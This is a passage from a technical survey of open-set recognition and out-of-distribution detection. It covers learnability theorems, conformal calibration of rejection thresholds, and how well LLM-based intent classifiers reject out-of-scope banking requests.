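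Another test showed that detectors also fail to use some of the information in the features. The researchers compressed the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the pooled known and unknown images varied most, and kept whichever number gave the best detection with the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them in advance without knowing which unknown images will appear.

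Logits fail in different ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier rightly gives no single label high confidence. These images belong to the training distribution, but when Li and colleagues compared them with images of unknown classes, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60. Photographs of striped textures, which belong to no known class, got the same confidence as known images, and detection was close to chance. A threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones, averaged over 14 networks and several sets of unknown images.

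Several repairs help less than one might expect:

- Combining a feature score with a logit score, as ViM does, improved results for some networks and sets of unknown images but not consistently.
- Training with collected outliers improved the detection of most new classes. It also cost more than 10 points of accuracy on known classes whose images had changed in style (a covariate shift).
- Adding an "unknown" class worked when the unknown objects in training resembled those in use. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown class, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
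- Averaging over many plausible versions of the network captures uncertainty about its weights. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but the number of unknown objects in the world stays the same.

One could instead model the training images directly and reject inputs with low probability density. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unknown depends on the ratio p(x | unknown) / p(x | known), and a model of the known data gives only the denominator. A better model of the known data can therefore be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one feature, where known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the known inputs gives an AUROC of about 86. Shifting that model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data terribly but raises the AUROC to 92, because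 larger values then always count as less familiar.

### How far the objection reaches

The test can't establish that the "irreducible error" is truly irreducible, because the oracle was linear and used features from the last hidden layer only. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate images that the oracle could not. The error also depends on the network, and Li and colleagues found that it shrinks, though slowly, with larger networks and more training data. They recommend training on many classes beforehand. This agrees with the improvement from 76 to 89 in the CIFAR-100 experiment, and with Vaze and colleagues' results if "a better classifier" means one with richer features.

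Some errors on Li and colleagues' list would be acceptable in practice. Their tests count it as a mistake when a known photograph with several objects scores low. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that rejecting a known image the network would have misclassified may be an advantage, because the wrong label would cause trouble later. That depends on the task. A person sorting rejected photographs would need to know which show a new species and which show two familiar ones, and a single score does not contain that information. It also does not show whether a photograph combines familiar parts in a new way.

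A dog that the network cannot distinguish from a cat is a harder objection to answer. No threshold on any of the five scores can reject it without also rejecting cats, and the designer cannot detect the problem from accuracy on the known classes. Vaze and colleagues' argument still holds as a comparison, since specialised methods that use the same features fail in the same way. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. A designer who relies on a good classifier assumes that unknown images will lack the features that distinguish the known classes. The evidence from images supports this assumption far better when the unknown is a porcupine among vehicles than when it is one bird species among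 others.

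## What can be guaranteed about inputs never seen

The strongest argument for the third view is Zhang and colleagues' proof that rejection needs assumptions about the unknown, because the proof also applies to methods designed for rejection. *GradPCA* (2025) contains a short version of the theorem, which states that for any detector and any distribution of known inputs, there is a distribution of unknown inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Suppose the bank assistant accepts 95% of the requests it supports. It must then treat some region of feature space as known, and every unsupported request could fall inside that region. If they all do, and supported and unsupported requests are equally common, the assistant correctly accepts or rejects only 47.5% of requests, slightly worse than a coin toss.

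Bounding the known region or fitting a Weibull distribution to its edge only changes which unknown inputs cause the failure. Anyone who prefers such a method to a good ordinary classifier has to argue that its assumptions fit the unknown inputs better. The theorem is no reason to prefer the ordinary classifier either, since the same construction also makes the maximum logit fail. A guarantee applies to typed requests only if its assumptions hold for them.

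### Learning to reject without examples of the unknown

Learning theory states such guarantees in terms of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. In ordinary classification, an algorithm receives labelled examples and picks a function from a fixed family, such as all the functions that one neural network can compute. The family is learnable if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, some number of examples brings the error within ε of the family's best with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every data distribution. For yes/no labels, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

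Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the definition to rejection. A possible world now consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share π of unknown inputs in use. The algorithm receives examples of known inputs only. As their number grows, its expected risk must approach the lowest risk in the family, in every world that the designer wants to cover. The risk of a function h is

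R_π(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

where R_in is the average penalty on known inputs, including the penalty for choosing the wrong known class, and R_out is the average penalty on unknown inputs.

The training examples contain no information about π, so the guarantee has to hold whatever its value. This leads to a necessary condition. For every π from 0 up to but not including 1,

min R_π(h) = (1 − π) min R_in(h) + π min R_out(h)

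Each minimum is the lowest risk that any function in the family can reach, and a different function may reach each one. The equation holds only if there is no trade-off, meaning that the family can do as well on both kinds of input together as on each separately. The condition is also sufficient if only one pair of known and unknown distributions is possible and only π is uncertain.

### Why overlap blocks learning

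The condition fails when the same input can be either known or unknown. Suppose the message "card problem", with no further detail, makes up 10% of supported requests, sent by people who have lost a card, and 20% of unsupported ones, sent by people whose card doesn't work abroad. Suppose also that the assistant handles every other request perfectly.

The right-hand side of the equation is 0, because a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on known requests and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unknown requests. The left-hand side uses a single rule for both, which adds 0.2π to its error if it accepts "card problem" and 0.1(1 − π) if it rejects it. Both amounts are above 0 for every π between 0 and 1, so the two sides differ.

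More examples of known requests cannot fix this. If 10% of requests are unknown, accepting "card problem" has a risk of 0.02 and rejecting it has a risk of 0.09. If half are unknown, accepting it has a risk of 0.10 and rejecting it has a risk of 0.05. The training examples look the same in both cases, so the algorithm makes the same choice in both, and in at least one of them its risk is above the lowest possible.

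Fang and colleagues conclude that rejection is not learnable across every possible distribution of known and unknown inputs, for any family of functions that contains more than one way of dividing inputs into known and unknown. For networks and softmax or energy scores with a single known class, learning is impossible if known and unknown inputs overlap in even one of the distributions to be covered. They conjecture that there are some exceptions when the known classes also overlap with one another, because even the best function then makes errors on known inputs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) claims to prove that overlap between known and unknown inputs is possible in every real-world dataset. Overlap is most likely for unknown inputs that closely resemble known ones, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of detecting these as an open question.

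### Known and unknown inputs that never coincide

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which shows that rejection can be unlearnable even when no input can be both known and unknown. It applies to families of classifiers that have a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks normally have a finite VC dimension, which makes ordinary classification learnable but is not enough to make rejection learnable.

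Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In uniform learning, the designer can state in advance how many examples are enough, whichever world is the real one. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm draws examples until a stopping rule applies, which is certain to happen eventually, but no number fixed in advance covers every world. They show that even non-uniform learning is not guaranteed when there is no overlap, and this time the result holds with no limit on the family of functions.

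Their proof uses rules that accept every point between 0 and 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of 1, since no rule can reject two points. Yet a finite sample of known inputs is consistent with infinitely many of these rules, each with the unknown inputs at a different point that the sample missed. An algorithm that guards against all these possibilities must also reject most known inputs. This example disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some rule in the family made no errors.

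Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if π is the share of unknown requests, every learning rule has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) in some setting where known and unknown requests do not overlap. If 5% of requests are unknown, that is 0.0475. An assistant that never rejects anything has a risk of 0.05 when only wrong acceptances and rejections count, so no learning rule can guarantee a risk more than a twentieth lower.

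### Assumptions that make learning possible

Stronger assumptions about the shape and position of the two distributions help. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
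| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| No overlap, and the known inputs have a density on a convex region | Yes | No, with two or more features |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The density condition in the last row rules out distributions that concentrate their probability on the edge of the region, where any finite sample would miss most of that probability.

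The second row has the simplest algorithm. If no unknown input lies within τ of a known one (the gap assumption), the assistant can draw a ball of radius τ around every training example and accept whatever falls inside a ball. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the examples fill the region where known inputs lie. Bendale and Boult define open space as everything outside such balls, so under the gap assumption, zero open space risk also means that the assistant accepts no unknown inputs.

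The third row matters more for near unknowns because it doesn't require a gap between known and unknown inputs. If the density of unknown inputs is zero on the known region and cannot rise steeply, few of them can lie very close to a known input. Small enough balls around the known inputs therefore contain hardly any unknown ones.

Both algorithms need a constant in advance, either the width of the gap or a limit on how steeply the density can change. The width of the gap cannot be estimated from known examples. The number of examples needed can also be very large. If the known region is a ball of radius 2τ, its volume with d features is 2^d times that of a ball of radius τ, so covering it takes at least 2^d examples, which is 4 with two features and over a million with 20. The number would be smaller if real feature vectors vary in far fewer directions than the network has features, but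 that is a further assumption.

The most hopeful bound comes from an older paper, *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It proves that the gap between an algorithm's risk and the best possible risk can shrink at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of known examples. This is the same rate as in ordinary classification, and it means that a hundred times more examples cut the gap to about a tenth.

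The algorithm scatters artificial points evenly over feature space and estimates how common known examples are around each one. It treats points in empty areas as examples of an unknown class and trains the classifier on them together with the real examples. The proof assumes that the family of functions contains one that separates known from unknown inputs perfectly over the whole space. Under this assumption, the best function for evenly scattered unknowns makes no errors anywhere outside the known region, and therefore none on the real unknowns, wherever they lie.

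Assuming perfect separation excludes the "card problem" case. Without that assumption, the bound has two more terms that do not shrink with more data, one of which measures how much the real unknowns differ from the evenly scattered ones. The 2021 paper leaves the consequences of dropping the assumption as an open problem, which later impossibility theorems partly answer. The rate also leaves out a small term for areas where known inputs are rare.

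The experiments give limited support. The paper demonstrates the 1/√n rate on two crescent-shaped clusters of points, with unknown points drawn evenly from the surrounding area, exactly as the algorithm assumes. On splits of real image collections, its algorithm had a higher macro-F1 than OpenMax in all five tests, for example 0.71 against 0.62 on CIFAR-10. But the version used on real images estimates the empty areas with a faster method than the one in the proof, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

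### Requests of bounded length

A 2024 theorem by Fang and colleagues seems to suit text. For neural networks with softmax or energy scores, a large enough network makes rejection learnable in every setting where known and unknown classes don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Requests of bounded length meet that condition. With a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and at most ten pieces per request, there are about 6 × 10^44 possible requests.

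The theorem is useless at that size. A companion result for a single known class shows that the family must contain every possible division of the inputs into accepted and rejected, except the one that rejects everything. A network that can represent all these divisions needs at least one bit of storage for each possible request. The guarantee also covers cases where "I lost my card" is supported and "I've lost my card" is not, with no pattern connecting the two. In such cases, an algorithm can safely accept a request only if it has already seen that exact request.

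The corresponding theorem for AUROC is just as restrictive. It rules out learning once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the family's comparisons between two inputs. If d is one million, the limit is roughly half a billion inputs, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words already allows one billion three-word requests.

A bank can reasonably assume that similar wordings usually express the same intent. A useful guarantee would depend entirely on that assumption, whether or not the number of possible requests were finite.

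### A bound on wrongly rejected requests

A different guarantee is available because it concerns only known inputs. Split conformal prediction holds some known examples out of training and uses them to calibrate the threshold. The bank might set aside 99 supported requests and score each one for familiarity. When a new request arrives, the assistant scores it too and counts how many of the 99 scored the same or lower. With a 5% limit on wrong rejections, it rejects the new request if that count is at most 4.

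If the new request is a supported one from the same source as the other 99, each of the 100 requests is equally likely to be the most unusual, the second most unusual, and so on. The chance that the new one is among the five most unusual is therefore 5 in 100, and ties can only lower it. In general, with M calibration examples and a limit ε, the assistant rejects if

(1 + number of calibration examples at least as unusual) / (M + 1) ≤ ε

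*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a slightly looser bound, ε + 1/(M + 1), which is 6% here. The reasoning assumes nothing about the shape of the score's distribution or the quality of the classifier, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the 100 requests arrived carries no information.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 requests, the true rate of wrong rejections typically falls between 3% and 7%. With 999 requests, it is usually within 0.7 points of 5%. The 5% is also an average over intents, so if transfers make up 5% of supported requests, the assistant could reject every transfer request and still meet the limit. The bank can calibrate each intent separately, but it needs at least 19 examples per intent, because with fewer the rule can never reject anything.

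The guarantee does not limit how many unsupported requests are accepted. A score that was random noise would satisfy it, rejecting 5% of supported requests and 5% of unsupported ones. Similarly, if the network cannot distinguish a dog from a cat, it rejects dogs only as often as cats, a case discussed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The guarantee also no longer holds if the supported requests change. If the bank adds voice input and transcribed speech scores as more unusual than typing, the rate of wrong rejections can rise to any level.

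### SCOPE on broad and narrow boundaries

SCOPE applies conformal calibration to services built on large language models, and its results show both weaknesses. Without changing the language model, it fits a linear classifier to each layer's vector for the last token of the request, to tell supported requests from a sample of unsupported ones. It keeps the layer with the best AUROC on further sample unknowns, then sets the threshold using only known examples. The method therefore needs sample unknowns, as OpenMax did for its tuning, although its bound on wrong rejections does not.

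The last part is a running test of whether a stream of requests contains more rejections than the calibrated rate explains. The test keeps a product that starts at 1. With the default settings and 99 calibration examples, it multiplies the product by 0.30/0.06 = 5 for every rejection and by 0.70/0.94 = 0.74 for every acceptance. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, so three rejections in a row at the start of the stream are enough. If the stream contains only ordinary supported requests, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. With these factors, the product tends to grow only if the assistant rejects more than about 15% of requests. The test therefore suits a stream made up largely of unknown requests and would usually miss a small share of them mixed into normal traffic.

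Li, Wang and colleagues compared ways of scoring the chosen layer, all with a 5% limit on wrong rejections. The table gives results for the linear classifier and the Mahalanobis distance as percentages.

| Known requests or texts | Test inputs | Linear: AUROC / rejected | Mahalanobis: AUROC / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation sentences | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 75 / 40 | 84 / 0 |
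| Travel intents | Banking intents | 98 / 94 | 99 / 92 |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 45 / 4 | 70 / 18 |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of supported requests | 60 / 13 | 100 / 100 |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 50 / 6 | 50 / 5 |

Broad differences are easy to detect, and in the last row the rejection rate for new inputs of the known kind stays close to the limit. But on the 39 banking intents, the linear classifier rejects only 4% of unsupported requests, no more than it would reject if they were supported. In another comparison on the same banking collection, the linear classifier's AUROC was 96%, against 67% for the Mahalanobis distance and 47% for the softmax score. Its performance presumably depends on how closely the sample unknowns resemble the later ones.

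The newsgroup row shows that a decent AUROC does not ensure useful rejection. The Mahalanobis distance ranks 84% of known-unknown pairs correctly but rejects none of the unknown texts, because they all look less unusual than the strangest 5% of newsgroup posts.

Paraphrasing violated exchangeability. When a language model reworded supported requests while keeping their intent, the Mahalanobis score rejected all of them, although the calibrated limit was 5%. A single test can also exceed the limit without any deliberate change to the requests. In one test on banking intents, the linear classifier wrongly rejected 8.6% of supported requests. This result does not contradict the guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets.

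### How many rejections are right

How far the bank can trust a rejection depends on the share of requests that are unsupported, as well as on the assistant's error rates. Suppose the assistant accepts 95% of supported requests and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. If 5% of 10,000 requests are unsupported, it rejects 400 of the 500 unsupported requests and 475 of the 9,500 supported ones, so only 46% of its rejections are right. If half are unsupported, it rejects 4,000 unsupported requests and 250 supported ones, so 94% of its rejections are right.

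For the same reason, no threshold is best for all traffic. Rejecting inputs with a given score pays off if

(density of unknown inputs at that score) / (density of known inputs at that score) > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a missed unknown)

If both kinds of error are equally bad and 5% of requests are unsupported, a request should be rejected only when its density among unsupported requests is more than 19 times its density among supported ones. If half of requests are unsupported, the ratio has to exceed just 1. If accepting an unsupported request is ten times as bad as rejecting a supported one, the threshold at 5% falls to 1.9. A bank can tolerate more wrong rejections if it only asks the customer to rephrase than if it sends every rejected request to a member of staff.

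If 5% of requests are unsupported, raising the share of rejections that are correct from 46% to 94% would require the assistant to wrongly reject only 0.27% of supported requests while still catching 80% of unsupported ones. At that error rate, conformal calibration needs about 370 examples before it can reject anything, and catching 80% of unsupported requests requires a score that separates them from supported ones much better.

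### Estimating missed unknowns from live traffic

Conformal calibration bounds wrong rejections, but the designer also wants to know how many unsupported requests get through. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show that unlabelled live traffic can provide this. They need a clean set of known examples, a sample of traffic, and the share π of unknown inputs in it. If the threshold rejects a share f of the clean examples and a share r of the traffic, the share of unknown inputs it catches is

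(r − (1 − π) f) / π

For the bank, r is 8.75%, f is 5% and π is 5%, which gives (0.0875 − 0.0475) / 0.05 = 80%. The designer can move the threshold until the estimate reaches a target such as 95%. With a poor score, this causes more wrong rejections but does not invalidate the guarantee.

Dividing by π magnifies any error in r. If chance raises the measured r from 8.75% to 9.25%, the estimate rises from 80% to 90%. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples required therefore grows with 1/π². For 95% confidence that the detection rate falls at most 5 points short of the target, their bound requires about 7,900 examples in each set if half the traffic is unknown, and about 1.3 million if 5% is. In tests on artificial data with a target of 95%, the detection rate often fell short when the samples and π were small.

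An upper limit on π is enough, provided that unknown inputs tend to score as more unusual than known ones. If the bank assumes π is 10% when it is actually 5%, the formula gives 43% instead of 80%, and the bank sets a stricter threshold than it needs. It could get a reasonable limit by reading a sample of its logs.

This improves on using known examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which treats OOD detection with one known class as learning from positive examples only, cites a proof by Mansouri and Ben-David that adding unlabelled data makes it a different problem. But the method of Liu and colleagues assumes that future unknown inputs come from the same distribution as those in the traffic sample. When a competitor launches a new kind of account and customers start asking the bank about it, the old estimate cannot be used to predict how many of those questions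 the assistant will answer wrongly.

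## The case that scope is set by a description, not by distance from examples

A competitor's new account changes what customers ask, but not what the bank's assistant can do. The bank chose those tasks and can list them. In the fourth view, the designer gives this list to a model that can interpret ordinary language, and the model decides whether a request matches anything on it. This method doesn't require measuring how far a mortgage question is from the training sentences.

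Large language models made this practical, because the general text they learned from already covers mortgages and the many ways people talk about losing a card. The designer writes a prompt that names the supported intents, sometimes with a description or a few examples of each, and adds a label for requests that match none of them. If Q is the list and x the request, the classifier is a function f(x, Q) that returns either an intent in Q or "out of scope". In an ordinary classifier, training fixes the intents in the weights w_k, but here the list is an input, so the bank can change it without any training.

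### Two meanings of "unknown"

In the older definition, an unknown class is one without training examples. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it as a class missing from the list of names that the user supplies. Similarly, *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) describes the scope of an intent as all the utterances that can fall under it, whether or not anyone has collected them.

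Both definitions put the mortgage question out of scope, because it resembles no training sentence and matches no intent on the list. They give different results for "my plastic went down a storm drain". A detector based on distance may reject it because it shares almost no words with the training examples, but the customer has clearly lost a card, so the request is in scope. The detector may make the opposite mistake with "raise my transfer limit", which looks like a transfer request but matches nothing on the list. The difference is clearest when the bank withdraws an intent. If the assistant stops handling transfers, "Send 50 pounds to Anna" goes out of scope, even if that exact sentence was in the training data and its distance from the nearest example is zero.

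A description can also supply information that no number of examples contains. In Garov and Chaudhuri's proof, no finite sample reveals the rejected point, but one sentence could name it. In the bank's case, "The assistant cannot change transfer limits" likewise names a request to reject.

The fourth view therefore drops the assumption that known inputs lie close to training examples. It also drops Scheirer and colleagues' principle of indifference, since a model that has learned that "plastic" can mean a bank card has a reason to prefer one label even far from the examples. It keeps the finite set of known classes and the single extra class for everything else. Overlap is still a problem, because no wording of the list settles where a message such as "card problem" belongs.

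### The comparison on 150 intents

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested the approach on CLINC150, a public collection of 150 intents. Its test set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. They compared three systems. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the intent names and allowed it to answer "out of scope", but gave it no descriptions or examples. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on 15,250 labelled requests, including some out-of-scope ones. The third system was a simple classifier based on word frequencies. All results are percentages.

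| System | Supported requests given the right intent | Out-of-scope requests caught (recall) | F1 for out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Word frequencies | 90.7 | 36.4 | 51.7 |

Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa did, although it had seen no examples of them. But the F1 scores imply that Claude also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, against about 11 for RoBERTa. Over the whole test set, the two were statistically tied, at 88.5% and 89.1% correct.

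Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from where each system sets its threshold for rejection. RoBERTa rejects so rarely that a lower threshold would have caught more out-of-scope requests. Rodrigues and Vas report only one operating point per system and no AUROC, which would show which system ranks requests better. The comparison also depends on the share of out-of-scope requests, which is 18% in the test set. If it were 5%, as in the earlier bank example, about 56% of Claude's rejections would be correct, against about 93% of RoBERTa's. A bank that responds to a rejection only by asking the customer to rephrase might still prefer Claude.

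In their second experiment, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two lists of 75, as if for two applications, and trained RoBERTa on the first. It got 96.8% of the first application's requests right and 0% of the second's, because its output layer has no classes for the second list's intents. Claude, with only the relevant list in its prompt, got 94.3% and 93.9% right, respectively.

RoBERTa scored zero because of how the test was designed. A classifier that compares requests with stored examples could also serve the second application if it had examples for it, though perhaps not well, since one such classifier got only 64% of the full test set right with five examples per intent. The experiment also never tests Claude on the first list with requests that belong on the second, so Claude's 94% shows that a model can work from a new list, but not that it would reject intents the bank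 has removed from an old one.

### Intents left off the list

Two earlier studies ran the missing test and got much worse results. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the names of 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in a collection and counted how many requests from the remaining intents it rejected. They compared it with UniNL, a detector that trains on examples of the listed intents and scores each request by its distance from the nearest examples.

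| Share of intents listed | 77 banking intents: ChatGPT / UniNL | CLINC150: ChatGPT / UniNL |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39 / 93 | 58 / 77 |
| 50% | 22 / 78 | 37 / 80 |
| 75% | 16 / 86 | 33 / 84 |

ChatGPT did worse as the list of intents grew, and worse on the closely related banking intents than on the ten domains of CLINC150. With 40 intents listed, adding one example sentence per intent to the prompt raised the share of unsupported requests it caught from 32% to 46%, but with five per intent the share was only 33%. With five intents listed and five examples of each, it caught 89%, nearly as many as UniNL.

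*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 banking requests, deleting the correct intent for each and leaving the other 76. When the correct intent was on the list, GPT-4o chose it 69% of the time. When it was missing and the list offered "none-of-them", GPT-4o chose that option 1.8% of the time. Moving the option into the instructions raised this to 6.2%. On multiple-choice questions about children's stories, a much easier task, GPT-4o noticed a missing answer about 80% of the time and people did so 96% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the banking requests, where a neighbouring intent may sometimes be a defensible answer, so 1.8% may exaggerate the failure.

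These models are older than Claude Haiku 4.5, which probably explains part of the gap. The unknown requests also differ: a banking intent left off the list is almost always a near unknown, while the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 range more widely. Testing a recent model on held-out intents would separate the two explanations.

Results vary widely even for a single model. Arora and colleagues gave language models a description and retrieved examples of each intent. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96% of the out-of-scope requests in one set of real shopping queries, 59% in a second, and 4% in a third drawn from a question-and-answer forum. In a controlled experiment, they merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and varied the length of the list of intents. Broader intents and longer lists both lowered the AUROC for out-of-scope requests, and more for the language models than for a small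 trained classifier. Broader intents barely affected the language models' accuracy on supported requests, so a bank that replaced "lost card" with "card services" and tested only supported requests would not notice that its model had become worse at detecting out-of-scope ones.

### A list of names is still a closed set

Miller and colleagues found the same weakness in models that match images to text. A model such as CLIP turns the image and every class name into vectors and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Some name always has the most similar vector, just as some class always has the highest probability under softmax.

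They showed each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to six such models twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the right one, so that every answer in the second run was an error. They set a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run. Only 46% to 58% of the answers that passed were correct. Even with training on images from the whole internet, CLIP still labeled about 34,000 of the 50,000 photographs when their class was missing from the list.

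When Miller and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the list by adding the names of related classes, both accuracy and rejection got worse. They also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" as decoys and rejecting any photograph that matched a decoy best. In one model, 2,500 decoys cut the errors from 50,000 to under 23,000 but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 77% to 68%. Classifiers that were better at choosing among listed names were also better at rejecting, so the third view's link between accuracy and rejection seemed to hold for them.

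Language models have an advantage over CLIP because they can answer "out of scope". But that label applies only when no other label fits, which may be why longer lists of labels make it harder to use. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) found a similar weakness in a list of twelve kinds of political violence, where the language model's lowest F1, 0.40, was for "Other".

### What the description leaves open

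A short label settles few of the cases that customers bring. "Lost card", for example, leaves unclear whether to include stolen cards, cards kept by a cash machine, or cards left at home. Better descriptions help. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) had four open models classify political events. The average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with fuller definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

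Longer descriptions still leave gaps, as social scientists know from the codebooks they write for people who label texts by hand. Tai and Li report that trained coders in one case reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained coders had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing the answers down. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) adds that even experts who make no mistakes will mislabel texts if the definitions are incomplete. People tend to notice such gaps and ask, while a language model can "fail silently" by giving a plausible label.

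A written boundary is easier to repair than a radius in feature space. Tai and Li sorted errors by whether they came from the model, the reference labels or the text of the definitions, and rewrote only the definitions at fault. The errors they targeted became less frequent on new documents. A bank could likewise find that its assistant mishandles requests about cards swallowed by cash machines, and add a line about them to its written scope. But it can add lines only for cases someone has thought of, so customers with new problems will keep finding gaps.

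### The boundary the model applies

The model may also apply a different boundary from the one in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by shuffling definitions among labels, so that "rally" might carry the definition of "march". On news reports of protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the labels' original meanings 56% of the time. In a task with 49 policy categories, the figures were 3% and 30%. Further training on labelled examples increased reliance on the original meanings in all six combinations of model and task. If the bank defines "lost card" to exclude stolen cards, such a model may still include them because of the name's usual meaning.

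*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. Its evidence is that performance drops when the researchers swap or corrupt the definitions. But this drop shows only that the definitions influence the answers. In Mishra and colleagues' protest task, 32% of answers matched neither the old meaning nor the new one, which would also lower performance. Mishra and colleagues' test is limited too, because it used small models and shuffled definitions, which are stranger than any instruction a bank would write.

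He and Brandt reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook, and 21% of the predictions on a sample of 312 texts changed. Every label and definition stayed the same, so part of the boundary came from the model's sensitivity to order rather than from the written scope.

A written scope does not always keep out far unknowns, the requests that have nothing to do with the service. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants from prompts that set out allowed and forbidden requests, then sent them exam questions on unrelated subjects. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the questions, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 70%, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion refused 25%. Most models refused far fewer when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the assistant's own subject. Requests that resemble supported ones can therefore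 still mislead a model that has a written scope.

A 99% refusal rate measured on one set of questions does not bound the accepted region. Nothing in the method makes acceptance less likely as a request moves away from the supported ones, so a written scope does not limit open space risk. Conformal calibration could still limit wrong rejections if the model supplied a score, but the bank would need a collection of supported requests to calibrate on, and the written list was supposed to make that collection unnecessary.

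## Bounded regions and extreme value tails tried on text

The methods for bounding known classes limit how far an accepted request may lie from the supported ones, which a written scope does not do. Scheirer, Bendale, Boult and their colleagues developed and tested these methods on images, and whether the methods also work on language is the first of three disputes about applying open-set recognition to typed requests. Researchers have tried them on text since 2016, first on long documents and later on short requests. Enclosing each class in a limited region worked on both, but the Weibull fit brought little or no benefit.

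### A ball around each class of documents

The 1-vs-set machine confines a class between two planes, but the region between them is unbounded. *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016) replaced that region with a ball around the centre of each class and rejected any document outside every ball. Its method, cbsSVM, learns from each document's similarities to the class centre ("centre-based similarity") instead of from the words themselves.

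The system first turns each document into two lists of weighted counts, one for single words and one for pairs of neighbouring words. For each class and each kind of list, it computes a centre by averaging the class's documents and subtracting a smaller multiple of the average of all other documents, which weakens words that are common everywhere. It then compares each of a document's two lists with the matching centre using five similarity measures, which reduces thousands of counts to ten numbers. Finally, an SVM learns from those ten numbers to separate the class from the other known classes. A threshold on similarity to the centre corresponds to a ball around the centre in the original space.

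That correspondence depends on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity, for example, compares only the directions of two vectors, so a threshold on it gives a cone, which is unbounded. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* makes this point about its own distances and combines cosine with Euclidean distance to bound the region.

Fei and Liu define the open space of a class as everything outside its ball, up to the edge of a larger ball. A classifier that accepts exactly the inner ball therefore has zero open space risk whatever the radius, so the definition does not help to choose the radius. The SVM sets the radius from the gap between the class and the other known classes, which works poorly when there are few of them. In one test, the classifier was trained on only two groups of internet posts, one of which was about a graphics system called X Windows. When the other group was about motorcycles,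 the classifier detected 17% of the posts from eight unknown groups. When it was about Microsoft Windows, the classifier detected 51%, because the similar group forced a tighter ball. Vignotto and Engelke's objection to the Extreme Value Machine, that gaps between known classes contain no information about unknown ones, also applies here.

The method also assumes, as Fei and Liu acknowledge, that the documents of each class form a cloud that spreads equally in every direction. This is a strong assumption for a class of documents and perhaps a stronger one for an intent.

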